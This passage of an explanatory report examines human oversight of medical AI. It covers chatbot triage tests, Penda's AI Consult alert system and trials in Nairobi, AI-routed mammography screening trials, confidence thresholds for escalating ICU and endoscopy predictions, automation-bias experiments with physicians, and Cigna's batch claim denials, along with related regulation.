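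About 60% of the free-text answers handled uncertainty by making the advice conditional, for example by telling a patient with diabetes to check their ketones and go to the emergency department if the level was high or they couldn't check. This is often sensible, but it relies on the patient to take the measurement, read it correctly and remember the limit, possibly while getting sicker.

Physicians also disagree about the asthma case. The physician who audited the rerun did not think the patient had to go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines and argue that low oxygen, poor airflow and raised carbon dioxide together indicate that the patient's breathing may soon fail. For suspected appendicitis, by contrast, their physicians accepted either C or D.

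The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. However, the rerun did not include ChatGPT Health, so it does not show that the original findings about that product were wrong. When the original prompt included the asthma patient's measurements, the six newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so in 3 of 16.

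### How AI Consult produces an alert

Most clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The first version of AI Consult gave them feedback only when they pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs by itself:

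1. The clinician fills in a field of the electronic record, such as the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to the next one.
2. The record system sends everything entered so far to a language model, GPT-4o, with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserves each color.
3. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
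4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave the diagnosis and prescription unchanged. If they change either one, the model checks the record again.

Written definitions and examples, rather than a confidence score, set the threshold for a red alert, and Penda adjusted it by rewriting the prompt. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because so much of the diagnosis depends on them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered one at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because meeting it required far more documentation than its clinicians normally write.

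### The 2025 study of almost 40,000 visits

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the alerts from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other half, AI Consult ran in the background and stored its alerts without showing them. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. OpenAI was Penda's partner in the study, funded the work and selected the physicians.

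In the main period, from March 1, clinicians with alerts made fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The share of visits with a treatment error, calculated from these figures, fell from about 57% to 49%, so many errors remained. The physicians rating the visits were strict and often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They judged only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may come from fuller notes rather than better care.

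Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

The alert colors were informative about errors in diagnosis and treatment, but almost uninformative about errors in tests. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A clinician prone to automation bias could still take a green tick as approval, despite the 21% error rate.

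Penda measured whether clinicians responded by counting visits "left in red", meaning that the final check in at least one category was still red. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then made the alerts appear more reliably, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

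### The randomized trial that followed

A later trial could not show that fewer errors in the notes led to healthier patients, though they should eventually. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

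Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favored AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant before or after adjustment. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one is still possible. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as better.

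As part of the trial, Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

| What the clinician did | Red alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed part of it | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The reviewers judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Even if these included all 195 decisions that fully followed the advice, 521 of the other 805 were unjustified. Bad advice therefore can't explain most of the alerts that clinicians ignored. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the 2025 study relied on coaching and comparisons with peers. The lack of incentives may be one reason better advice did not produce a clear benefit for patients.

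### One asthma attack in both tools

The asthma patient in the triage test is 36 years old and has been wheezing for 12 hours. Four uses of a rescue inhaler have brought only partial relief. Oxygen saturation is 93% to 94%, and peak flow, a measure of how fast the patient can breathe out, is 320 liters a minute against a personal best of 520.

At home, the patient describes this to ChatGPT Health. They probably know about the wheezing and the inhaler but not their oxygen level. In the test, the chatbot usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Suppose it gives better advice this time and tells the patient to see a doctor that day, and to go to an emergency department if the inhaler stops helping. The patient feels a little better and goes to bed without seeking care.

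No one has tested the same case in AI Consult, but its rules suggest that if the clinical officer entered the complaint and skipped the vital signs, a red alert should prompt the officer to record them. If the officer then recorded the oxygen level, prescribed another inhaler and planned to send the patient home, a second red alert should recommend treatment and observation at the clinic. The officer could acknowledge that alert and still send the patient home without changing the treatment.

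| | ChatGPT Health | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool can observe | What the patient types, and any medical records they have connected | What the clinician has entered so far |
| Who must act | The patient | The clinical officer |
| What remains if nobody does | At most a conversation that ends with the advice | The notes, the alert and a visit left in red |
| Who could notice | Nobody, unless the patient returns or tells someone | Penda's managers, from the stored alerts |

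The patient's silence is hard to interpret. They may have stayed in bed, recovered, called their own doctor or gone to a hospital that has no connection to OpenAI. To find out, someone would have to ask the patient or match the conversation with hospital records. Even Penda, which routinely calls its patients, doesn't reach most of them.

Patients' later behaviour can also be a misleading sign of whether the advice was good. In the Nairobi study, 8% of patients who had received unsuitable medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who had received only suitable ones, perhaps because the patients with unsuitable medicines had got what they wanted.

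The clinical officer's decision leaves much better evidence. The officer was responsible for the patient, and the system stored the alert and the notes from before and after it. Penda can count the visits left in red for each clinician and read the individual cases. But Korom and colleagues point out that a red visit can mean that the clinician never saw the alert, didn't read it or had a good reason to disagree. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. If officers had to enter a short reason for keeping the original plan, Penda could tell a considered override from a careless click, though this would add work to every disputed alert.

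Two deaths during the study show how a missing record can hinder an investigation. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died in the group whose clinicians could not see alerts, although AI Consult had stored several red alerts about the case. In the group with visible alerts, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw that advice, because the system did not yet display red alerts reliably or record when clinicians acknowledged them.

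### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive too many alerts can develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss them without reading, including the important ones. Penda had this problem during testing, when acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field and so started another check, sometimes of a note the clinician was still writing. This caused a series of inappropriate pop-ups until the engineers stopped acknowledgments from triggering new checks. Some clinicians still complained of too many alerts in the survey at the end of the study.

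An invented example shows why a more sensitive system can protect fewer patients. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 visits involve a serious mistake.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Red alerts | 60 | 400 |
| Serious mistakes with an alert | 15 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that clinicians read properly | 80% | 50% |
| Serious mistakes they notice | 12 | 10 |

The loose threshold triggers an alert for every mistake, but clinicians notice fewer mistakes than they do with the strict threshold. One in 20 alerts concerns a serious mistake under the loose threshold, compared with one in four under the strict one, so a busy clinician learns that closing the pop-up is usually harmless. Counting only the mistakes that triggered an alert would make the loose threshold look better.

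AI Consult gave red alerts at a rate closer to the loose threshold's. At first, 45% of visits in the AI group began with at least one red result. That share fell to 35% by the end of the study as clinicians learned to avoid common omissions. When red appears in more than a third of visits, clinicians can't use it to tell which patients are in unusual danger. A missing temperature reading and an infant who needs oxygen could produce the same red pop-up. A separate level for immediate danger might help, as long as Penda kept it rare.

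Neither Nairobi study varied the number of alerts, so it is unknown how much fatigue contributed to the ignored advice. Time pressure probably contributed too. In the 2025 study, visits in the AI group lasted a median of 16 minutes, compared with 13 in the other group, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. Some clinicians were also used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, by which time acting on an alert was inconvenient.

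Patients could develop a similar habit. If ChatGPT Health tells someone to see a doctor about a sore throat, then about harmless palpitations, then about a little blood after hard exercise, they have less reason to take that advice seriously when they have an asthma attack. The triage test used a new conversation for every prompt, so it could not measure this.

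## Breast screening and intensive care: scores that decide how much clinicians review

In Penda's clinics, a clinician saw every patient, and the software commented on the clinician's notes. Other medical systems use a score earlier, to decide how many people will look at a case (routing by score). A mammogram with a low score may go to one radiologist instead of two, or to none. Researchers have tested a similar rule on intensive care records, in which a prediction goes to a clinician only if the software's confidence in it is too low.

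### How MASAI assigned mammograms to radiologists

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could identify the women who need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the first full results.

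Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

| Score | Who read the images | What the software showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist | The score |
| 8–9 | One radiologist | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
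| 10 | Two radiologists | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10H, roughly the top 1% | Two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm | The score, an extra-high-risk flag and marks |

Recalling a woman means calling her back for more tests. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to read the images before turning on the marks. A radiologist who was unsure about a case, even one with a low score, could also send it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

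The manufacturer had set the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% of the women in the AI group scored 10. Another 0.7% had no score, nearly always because the software had failed, and their images went to two readers as usual. This default is sensible because if a missing score had counted as a low one, a software failure would have reduced review without anyone deciding to.

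### The results for cancers, recalls and workload

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the paper's rates.

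| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

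The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, 76 of whom had cancer.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of these cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). A real reduction of that size would be clinically relevant, but the trial can't distinguish this one from no change.

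The two groups were almost the same size and should have had about the same number of cancers, but two years later doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Radiologists probably found some of the AI group's 65 extra cancers early, and similar ones should appear in the other group at later screenings. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found three cases of the least aggressive form of early cancer in each group, which is a good sign. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show how many were worth finding early.

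MASAI also changed two things at once. It removed the second reader from most examinations and gave the remaining readers scores and marks, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. In this British study, a different AI program checked 10,889 women's mammograms alongside normal double reading in Aberdeen. The program flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Radiologists looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers.

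The researchers also simulated using the program only to replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that the images were normal. This cut the workload by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine reading had found, but it could not detect any others. The scores and marks therefore probably account for most of the extra cancers found in MASAI, while the routing saved the time.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

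In Spain, a trial called AITIC went further and left some mammograms to the software alone. Only examinations that scored above 7 in Transpara needed human readers, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) reports the results. The trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, low-risk examinations counted as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

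The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But it led to 15% more recalls, and the trial did not show that this increase was within the limit the researchers had set. None of the low-risk examinations led to a recall, so the extra recalls came from the examinations that radiologists still read, and the AI support made those radiologists recall more women.

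Detection rates leave out cancers that both strategies missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* shows how much this can matter. It is a retrospective study of 13,896 examinations, a sample with far more cancers than normal screening would contain. Skipping radiologist review for scores of 1 to 5 would have left 54% of the examinations unread. Those examinations included only 1.6% of the cancers found at screening, but 24% of the interval cancers.

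The radiologists had not caught those interval cancers either, so skipping the images would not have made things worse for these women. But a screening program that judged its cut-off only by the cancers its readers had found would conclude that low-scoring images were almost perfectly safe to skip.

### An intensive care rule that reduces to confidence

MASAI's score measured how suspicious an image looked. A system can instead route cases by how confident it is in its prediction. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) proposed lowering the confidence a prediction needs to go through without review if the model explains it well. They tested this on stored records from two databases, MIMIC-IV (one Boston hospital) and eICU (about 200 US hospitals).

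Their rule gives each prediction three marks between 0 and 1, and releases it without review if

0.60 × confidence + 0.44 × explanation quality + 0.16 × guideline alignment ≥ 0.70

The main test used 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients. A model used data from each patient's first 24 hours to predict whether they would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours, and it was wrong about 222 of them. The rule released 765 predictions, of which 18% were wrong, and escalated 235, of which 34% were wrong. The escalated predictions were therefore riskier, but simply releasing the 765 most confident predictions gave the same decision to release or escalate for 99.4% of patients, and let through 140 errors instead of 141.

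Confidence has the most effect on whether a prediction goes through. Explanation quality averaged 0.374 and guideline alignment 0.666, and at those averages a prediction goes through if its confidence is at least 71.5%. A typical difference in explanation quality between two patients moves that threshold by less than one percentage point, and a typical difference in guideline alignment moves it by about a tenth of a point. Confidence typically varied by 11 points. When the researchers fitted the weights to the data, all of the weight went to confidence.

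In 18 other combinations of model, task and database, the agreement was 100%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers gave every prediction from a given model the same average marks for explanation and guidelines. With those marks fixed, the rule had to give the same result as confidence alone.

Good explanations could still be useful for deciding what to escalate. The software marked explanations partly on whether they repeated the patient's data, and some of the explanations were wrong, for example calling a normal temperature a fever. Three physicians rated 50 explanations, and their ratings had no clear relation to the software's marks. A better measure might identify errors that confidence misses. Of the model's 222 errors, 141 passed the rule. One involved a 77-year-old with normal kidney function and normal vital signs. The model was 78% confident of a short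 stay, but the patient stayed for more than three days.

### A guarantee on the error rate

A threshold of 71.5% does not tell a hospital how many of the released predictions will be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested a method that starts from an error budget, the highest error rate the hospital will accept among predictions that nobody reviews:

1. Collect predictions for past patients whose outcomes are known.
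2. Try 26 confidence thresholds, from 50% to 100%.
3. At each one, count the errors among the predictions above it, and test whether the true error rate could still be over budget.
4. Use the lowest threshold that passes. If none passes, escalate everything.

The method gives a 95% chance that the error rate among released predictions stays within the budget, as long as future patients resemble the past ones. The test has to be strict because any of the 26 attempts could pass by luck. With a 20% budget, for example, no more than 8 of 100 predictions above the threshold may be wrong, or about 40 of 300.

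| | Death in hospital | Stay of more than 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of MIMIC-IV patients | 11% | 32% |
| Predictions released with a 10% budget | 86–97% | 0–1% |
| Predictions released with a 20% budget | not needed | 0–68%, depending on the model |

The difference comes largely from how common each outcome is. A model that predicted survival for every patient would be wrong only 11% of the time, which almost meets a 10% error budget. The real models only had to escalate a few uncertain cases to meet it.

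Long stays are much harder to predict. In the main test, the method used 500 past patients. The earlier rule would release about 382 of their predictions, of which about 70 would be wrong, while a 20% budget allows about 54 errors. Higher thresholds have lower error rates but leave fewer predictions to prove it. At a 20% budget, the method released 15% of predictions on average and none in half of the trial runs. More past patients would make the test less demanding but would not improve the model.

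The refusals are useful to a hospital because the original rule released 77% of these predictions without any indication that the model was too inaccurate to work alone.

The guarantee has a serious gap, though, because it counts all errors alike. Suppose 110 of 1,000 patients die, and the system releases 900 predictions, all of survival. If 60 of those 900 patients die, the error rate is 6.7%, which is within a 10% limit, even though the system wrongly predicted survival for more than half of the patients who died.

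### Confident misses in endoscopy

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with images from inside the digestive tract. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, they trained a model to tell abnormal images from normal ones, then tested it on 5,909 images with different pixel dimensions from the training images. The model classified 68% of them correctly. When it kept only the quarter it was most certain about and deferred the rest to an expert, its accuracy on the kept images rose to 85%.

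That looks like a success until one separates the two kinds of error. The paper's percentages imply roughly these counts for the 1,477 images that the model kept:

| | Abnormal image | Normal image |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 321 | 938 |
| Model was wrong | 204 | 14 |

The model missed 39% of the abnormal images in the group where its confidence was highest. Nearly all its errors in this group were missed abnormalities, the more dangerous kind of error, and no expert would have reviewed them. Accuracy rose mainly because the model recognized normal images very well in this group, and they made up almost two-thirds of it.

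Correcting the model's confidence would not have solved this. The researchers brought its stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, but their preferred correction did not change how the images ranked by certainty. A clinic that let the model keep the most certain quarter would therefore have had the same 204 misses. With a fixed confidence threshold, the model would have kept fewer images after the correction, which is safer, but it would still have misclassified the same images.

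When the researchers instead trained and tested the model on a random mix of the same images, the most certain quarter contained no errors. A hospital that ran only that test would have had no reason to expect the misses.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues suggest setting a minimum share of abnormalities that the system must catch, and using it to decide how many cases to defer. A clinic could also set a stricter threshold for "normal" results than for "abnormal" ones, as a lender could require more confidence for approvals than for refusals. If no threshold made the "normal" results safe enough, an expert would have to check all of them.

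### What a randomized trial adds

The intensive care and endoscopy studies applied a rule to old cases, so no reviewer took part. Yu and colleagues had to assume how many of the escalated errors a clinician would correct. If clinicians corrected all of them, 141 of the 222 errors would remain, and if they corrected half, about 181 would. If the 235 escalated cases were instead chosen at random and clinicians corrected every error in them, 170 would remain. The reviewers' accuracy can therefore matter more than how well the system chooses cases, and stored records don't show how accurate reviewers would be.

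MASAI measured how radiologists used the scores. They had instructions to recall almost everyone in the highest-risk group but recalled only 39%. Following the score more closely would have produced many more false alarms. The advantage in cancer detection was larger in the whole trial (29%) than in the first 80,000 women (20%), perhaps because the radiologists learned to work with the software, though chance could explain some of the difference. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations could not fully capture such changes in behavior, and that they assumed a lighter workload would not affect how well radiologists read scans.

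Knowing that a mammogram has a low score could also make a radiologist less careful. MASAI's researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms at low scores and miss fewer cancers at high ones. Researchers can't tell from old images whether that influence does more good than harm, because the radiologists who originally read them never saw a score.

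The trial's other advantage is that it measures interval cancers, which become known even if neither the radiologist nor the software noticed anything at screening. Because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, differences between the women themselves are unlikely to explain a difference in their later cancers. Some retrospective studies, including the Norwegian one, also count interval cancers, but they can't show whether a radiologist who could see the score would have found them.

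MASAI tested one program with one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and it doesn't show whether fewer women will die. It also tested only one set of cut-offs, so it didn't test a procedure that sends only 10H examinations to two readers. De Vries and colleagues used simulations to compare 17 procedures on data from one group of women, which no randomized trial could do at a reasonable cost. A clinic could use such a comparison to choose a procedure and then run a trial of it.

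### Reconstructing why a case had one reader

Suppose a woman develops breast cancer 14 months after a normal result and asks why only one radiologist looked at her mammogram. Her file contains a score of 9, but the score can't answer her question unless the file also contains the threshold used that day, because the clinic may have changed it since.

The file also needs the version of the AI software, because manufacturers update these programs regularly and a new version may score the old images differently. The version alone may not be enough, so the clinic should also record how the scale was set for its own images. MASAI's scale was meant to put about 30% of examinations at 3 or below. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such studies, reports that the same cut-off was expected to cover about half of the examinations in another study of Transpara 1.7.0.

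The mammography machine also affects how many mammograms an AI program flags. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a software upgrade on the machines roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI program would have recalled. A new threshold brought that share down from 47.7% to 13.0%. The AI program had not changed, so a log that recorded only its version would not have shown the cause. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

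When an examination has no score, the log should record why. In Aberdeen, an old coding error ended some staff members' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI program. The program also excluded about a tenth of the examinations it did receive. If the log only left the score blank, an auditor could not tell a technical failure from an examination the program was not designed to read.

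For the woman with a score of 9, the log should also show whether the radiologist turned on the marks, what they had concluded before doing so, and whether they considered a consensus meeting. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the software failed to mark the tumor or the radiologist saw the mark and dismissed it.

Systems that route by confidence need the same details recorded, including how they prepare the data. Yu and colleagues changed how they filled in missing values for one model. This raised the model's score for explanation quality, and the share of predictions released without review rose from 52% to 60%. A log of only the confidence and the formula would not show why clinicians were reviewing 80 fewer predictions in every 1,000.

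## Heart sounds and insurance denials: when human review does not catch errors

Escalation prevents an error only if the reviewer notices it. The loan and intensive care studies had to rely on the assumption that reviewers would. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by giving physicians an AI system that kept getting worse and measuring how well they corrected it.

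### How the heart-sound experiment worked

The study describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each person listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, saw two visual displays of each recording, and classified it as normal or abnormal. Half of the recordings were abnormal.

The participants also saw an AI recommendation for every recording, and the researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that errors became more common over four blocks of ten recordings.

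Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think for themselves before a machine's answer can influence them.

| Block | Wrong recommendations | AI accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
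|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than people without it |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than people without it |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, the participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three, they corrected some of the AI's errors, but they would have done better without the AI.

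In the last block, the sound and the displays came from different recordings, which should have been another sign that something was wrong. The mismatch could also have made the task harder, but the AI's bad advice better explains the decline, because the answers people gave before seeing the recommendation did not become significantly less accurate from block to block.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did. The other 30 did not report a decline, although the system had gone from nine right answers in ten to none.

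### Why forming a view first did not help

In the last block, people who answered before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval for this difference, from 2 points better to 27 points worse for people who answered first. This is good evidence that answering first didn't improve accuracy much in that block, and weaker evidence that it reduced accuracy.

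Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the system did, although those answers stayed about as accurate as before.

Some arithmetic makes it more plausible. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time without help, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right in 86% of cases, so it makes sense to defer. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, it is right in only 27% of disagreements, and the physician should nearly always keep their own answer. The participants had been given the 96% figure, and the procedure never showed them the right answer, so someone who heard a murmur when the AI recommended "normal" knew only that either they or the AI was wrong.

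Research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that order does matter. Clinicians who saw an AI suggestion before forming their own judgment were more likely to defer to it, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. The results may differ because the heart-sound system gave only "normal" or "abnormal", with no explanation to persuade people before they listened.

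The heart-sound experiment has limits. It tested one task in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no vital signs to check. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results. Real systems rarely fail this quickly or completely. But physicians at work face interruptions and time pressure that the participants didn't.

### Experience and training

Automation bias affects specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

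| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experienced radiologists resisted bad advice roughly twice as often as inexperienced ones, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the advice was bad. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but their study included only 11 experienced doctors, from many specialties.

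Training in AI doesn't remove the bias either. The newsletter AI-Rx summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the suggestions, and those errors still misled them. Since all the physicians had taken the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

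The bias may also be hard to correct through experience with the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. This is consistent with how few people noticed that the heart-sound system was failing.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The participants in these experiments at least looked at each case. In March 2023, the nonprofit news organization ProPublica published an investigation of the US health insurer Cigna by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong. It found doctors who rejected claims without opening the patient's file.

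Cigna's system, PXDX, compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for it. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the claim went to a company doctor. The doctors signed off on the denials in batches, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). On paper, a doctor had therefore reviewed each denial, as insurance laws and regulations require before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

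Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Those hours would have allowed two minutes each for 1% of the claims, with no time left for the rest. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, which would take about 20 hours at the average speed. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who described the process as "click and submit" and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

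A doctor's name on a denial looks the same whether the doctor studied the file or never opened it. The time records showed that doctors had not read the files, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have kept more than 70 doctors busy full time, so a lot of money was at stake in the review itself.

The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Many may have been correct under the patients' plans. But the doctors had no way to find the incorrect ones, for example when an unusual symptom justified a test that Cigna's list didn't accept for that diagnosis.

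Cigna replied that PXDX let it pay providers quickly and gave its medical directors time for more complex reviews. It added that a denial should not cost patients more if they used in-network providers. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed in an interview carried by the public broadcaster OPB that the system approved some claims automatically, but said the investigation was about the claims it denied. Cigna's first point doesn't address how doctors reviewed the denied claims. As for the cost to patients, former employees said Cigna knew that many people would pay such bills rather than appeal.

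Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They argued that it had broken a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025, the court dismissed parts of the case and let others go ahead. It considered the remaining claims plausible enough to pursue but did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

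### SB 1120 and Medicare's WISeR pilot

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The reviewer must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

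The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing that a list of codes isn't AI. It also requires the reviewing clinician to consider the patient's history, which a doctor who never opens the file can't do. Proving whether the reviewer did so is harder, because although the state may inspect the software, the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't specifically require the insurer to record which documents the reviewer opened. A regulator who sees only the signed denial would have no more evidence than a Cigna patient had in 2022. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

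Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, meet Medicare's coverage rules. If a company wants to deny coverage, a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must make the final decision. The agency that runs Medicare has said it will monitor the accuracy of these decisions.

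Checking the accuracy of decisions can catch wrong refusals that a clinician has signed. But if the AI is usually right, a reviewer who approves its decisions without reading them will score well and still miss the unusual patient. The companies also earn a share of the spending they prevent, though the agency adjusts the payments for quality. A clinician who overrides a refusal therefore reduces their employer's income, so the agency has more reason to demand evidence of how clinicians reach their decisions.

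### Doubts at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It contrasts nominal oversight with meaningful oversight, in which people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It gives a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that might warrant human approval every time. Cigna's process formally included that approval but left its doctors no time to use their ability to intervene.

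The FSB's final guidance, which is not binding, followed in October. It recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

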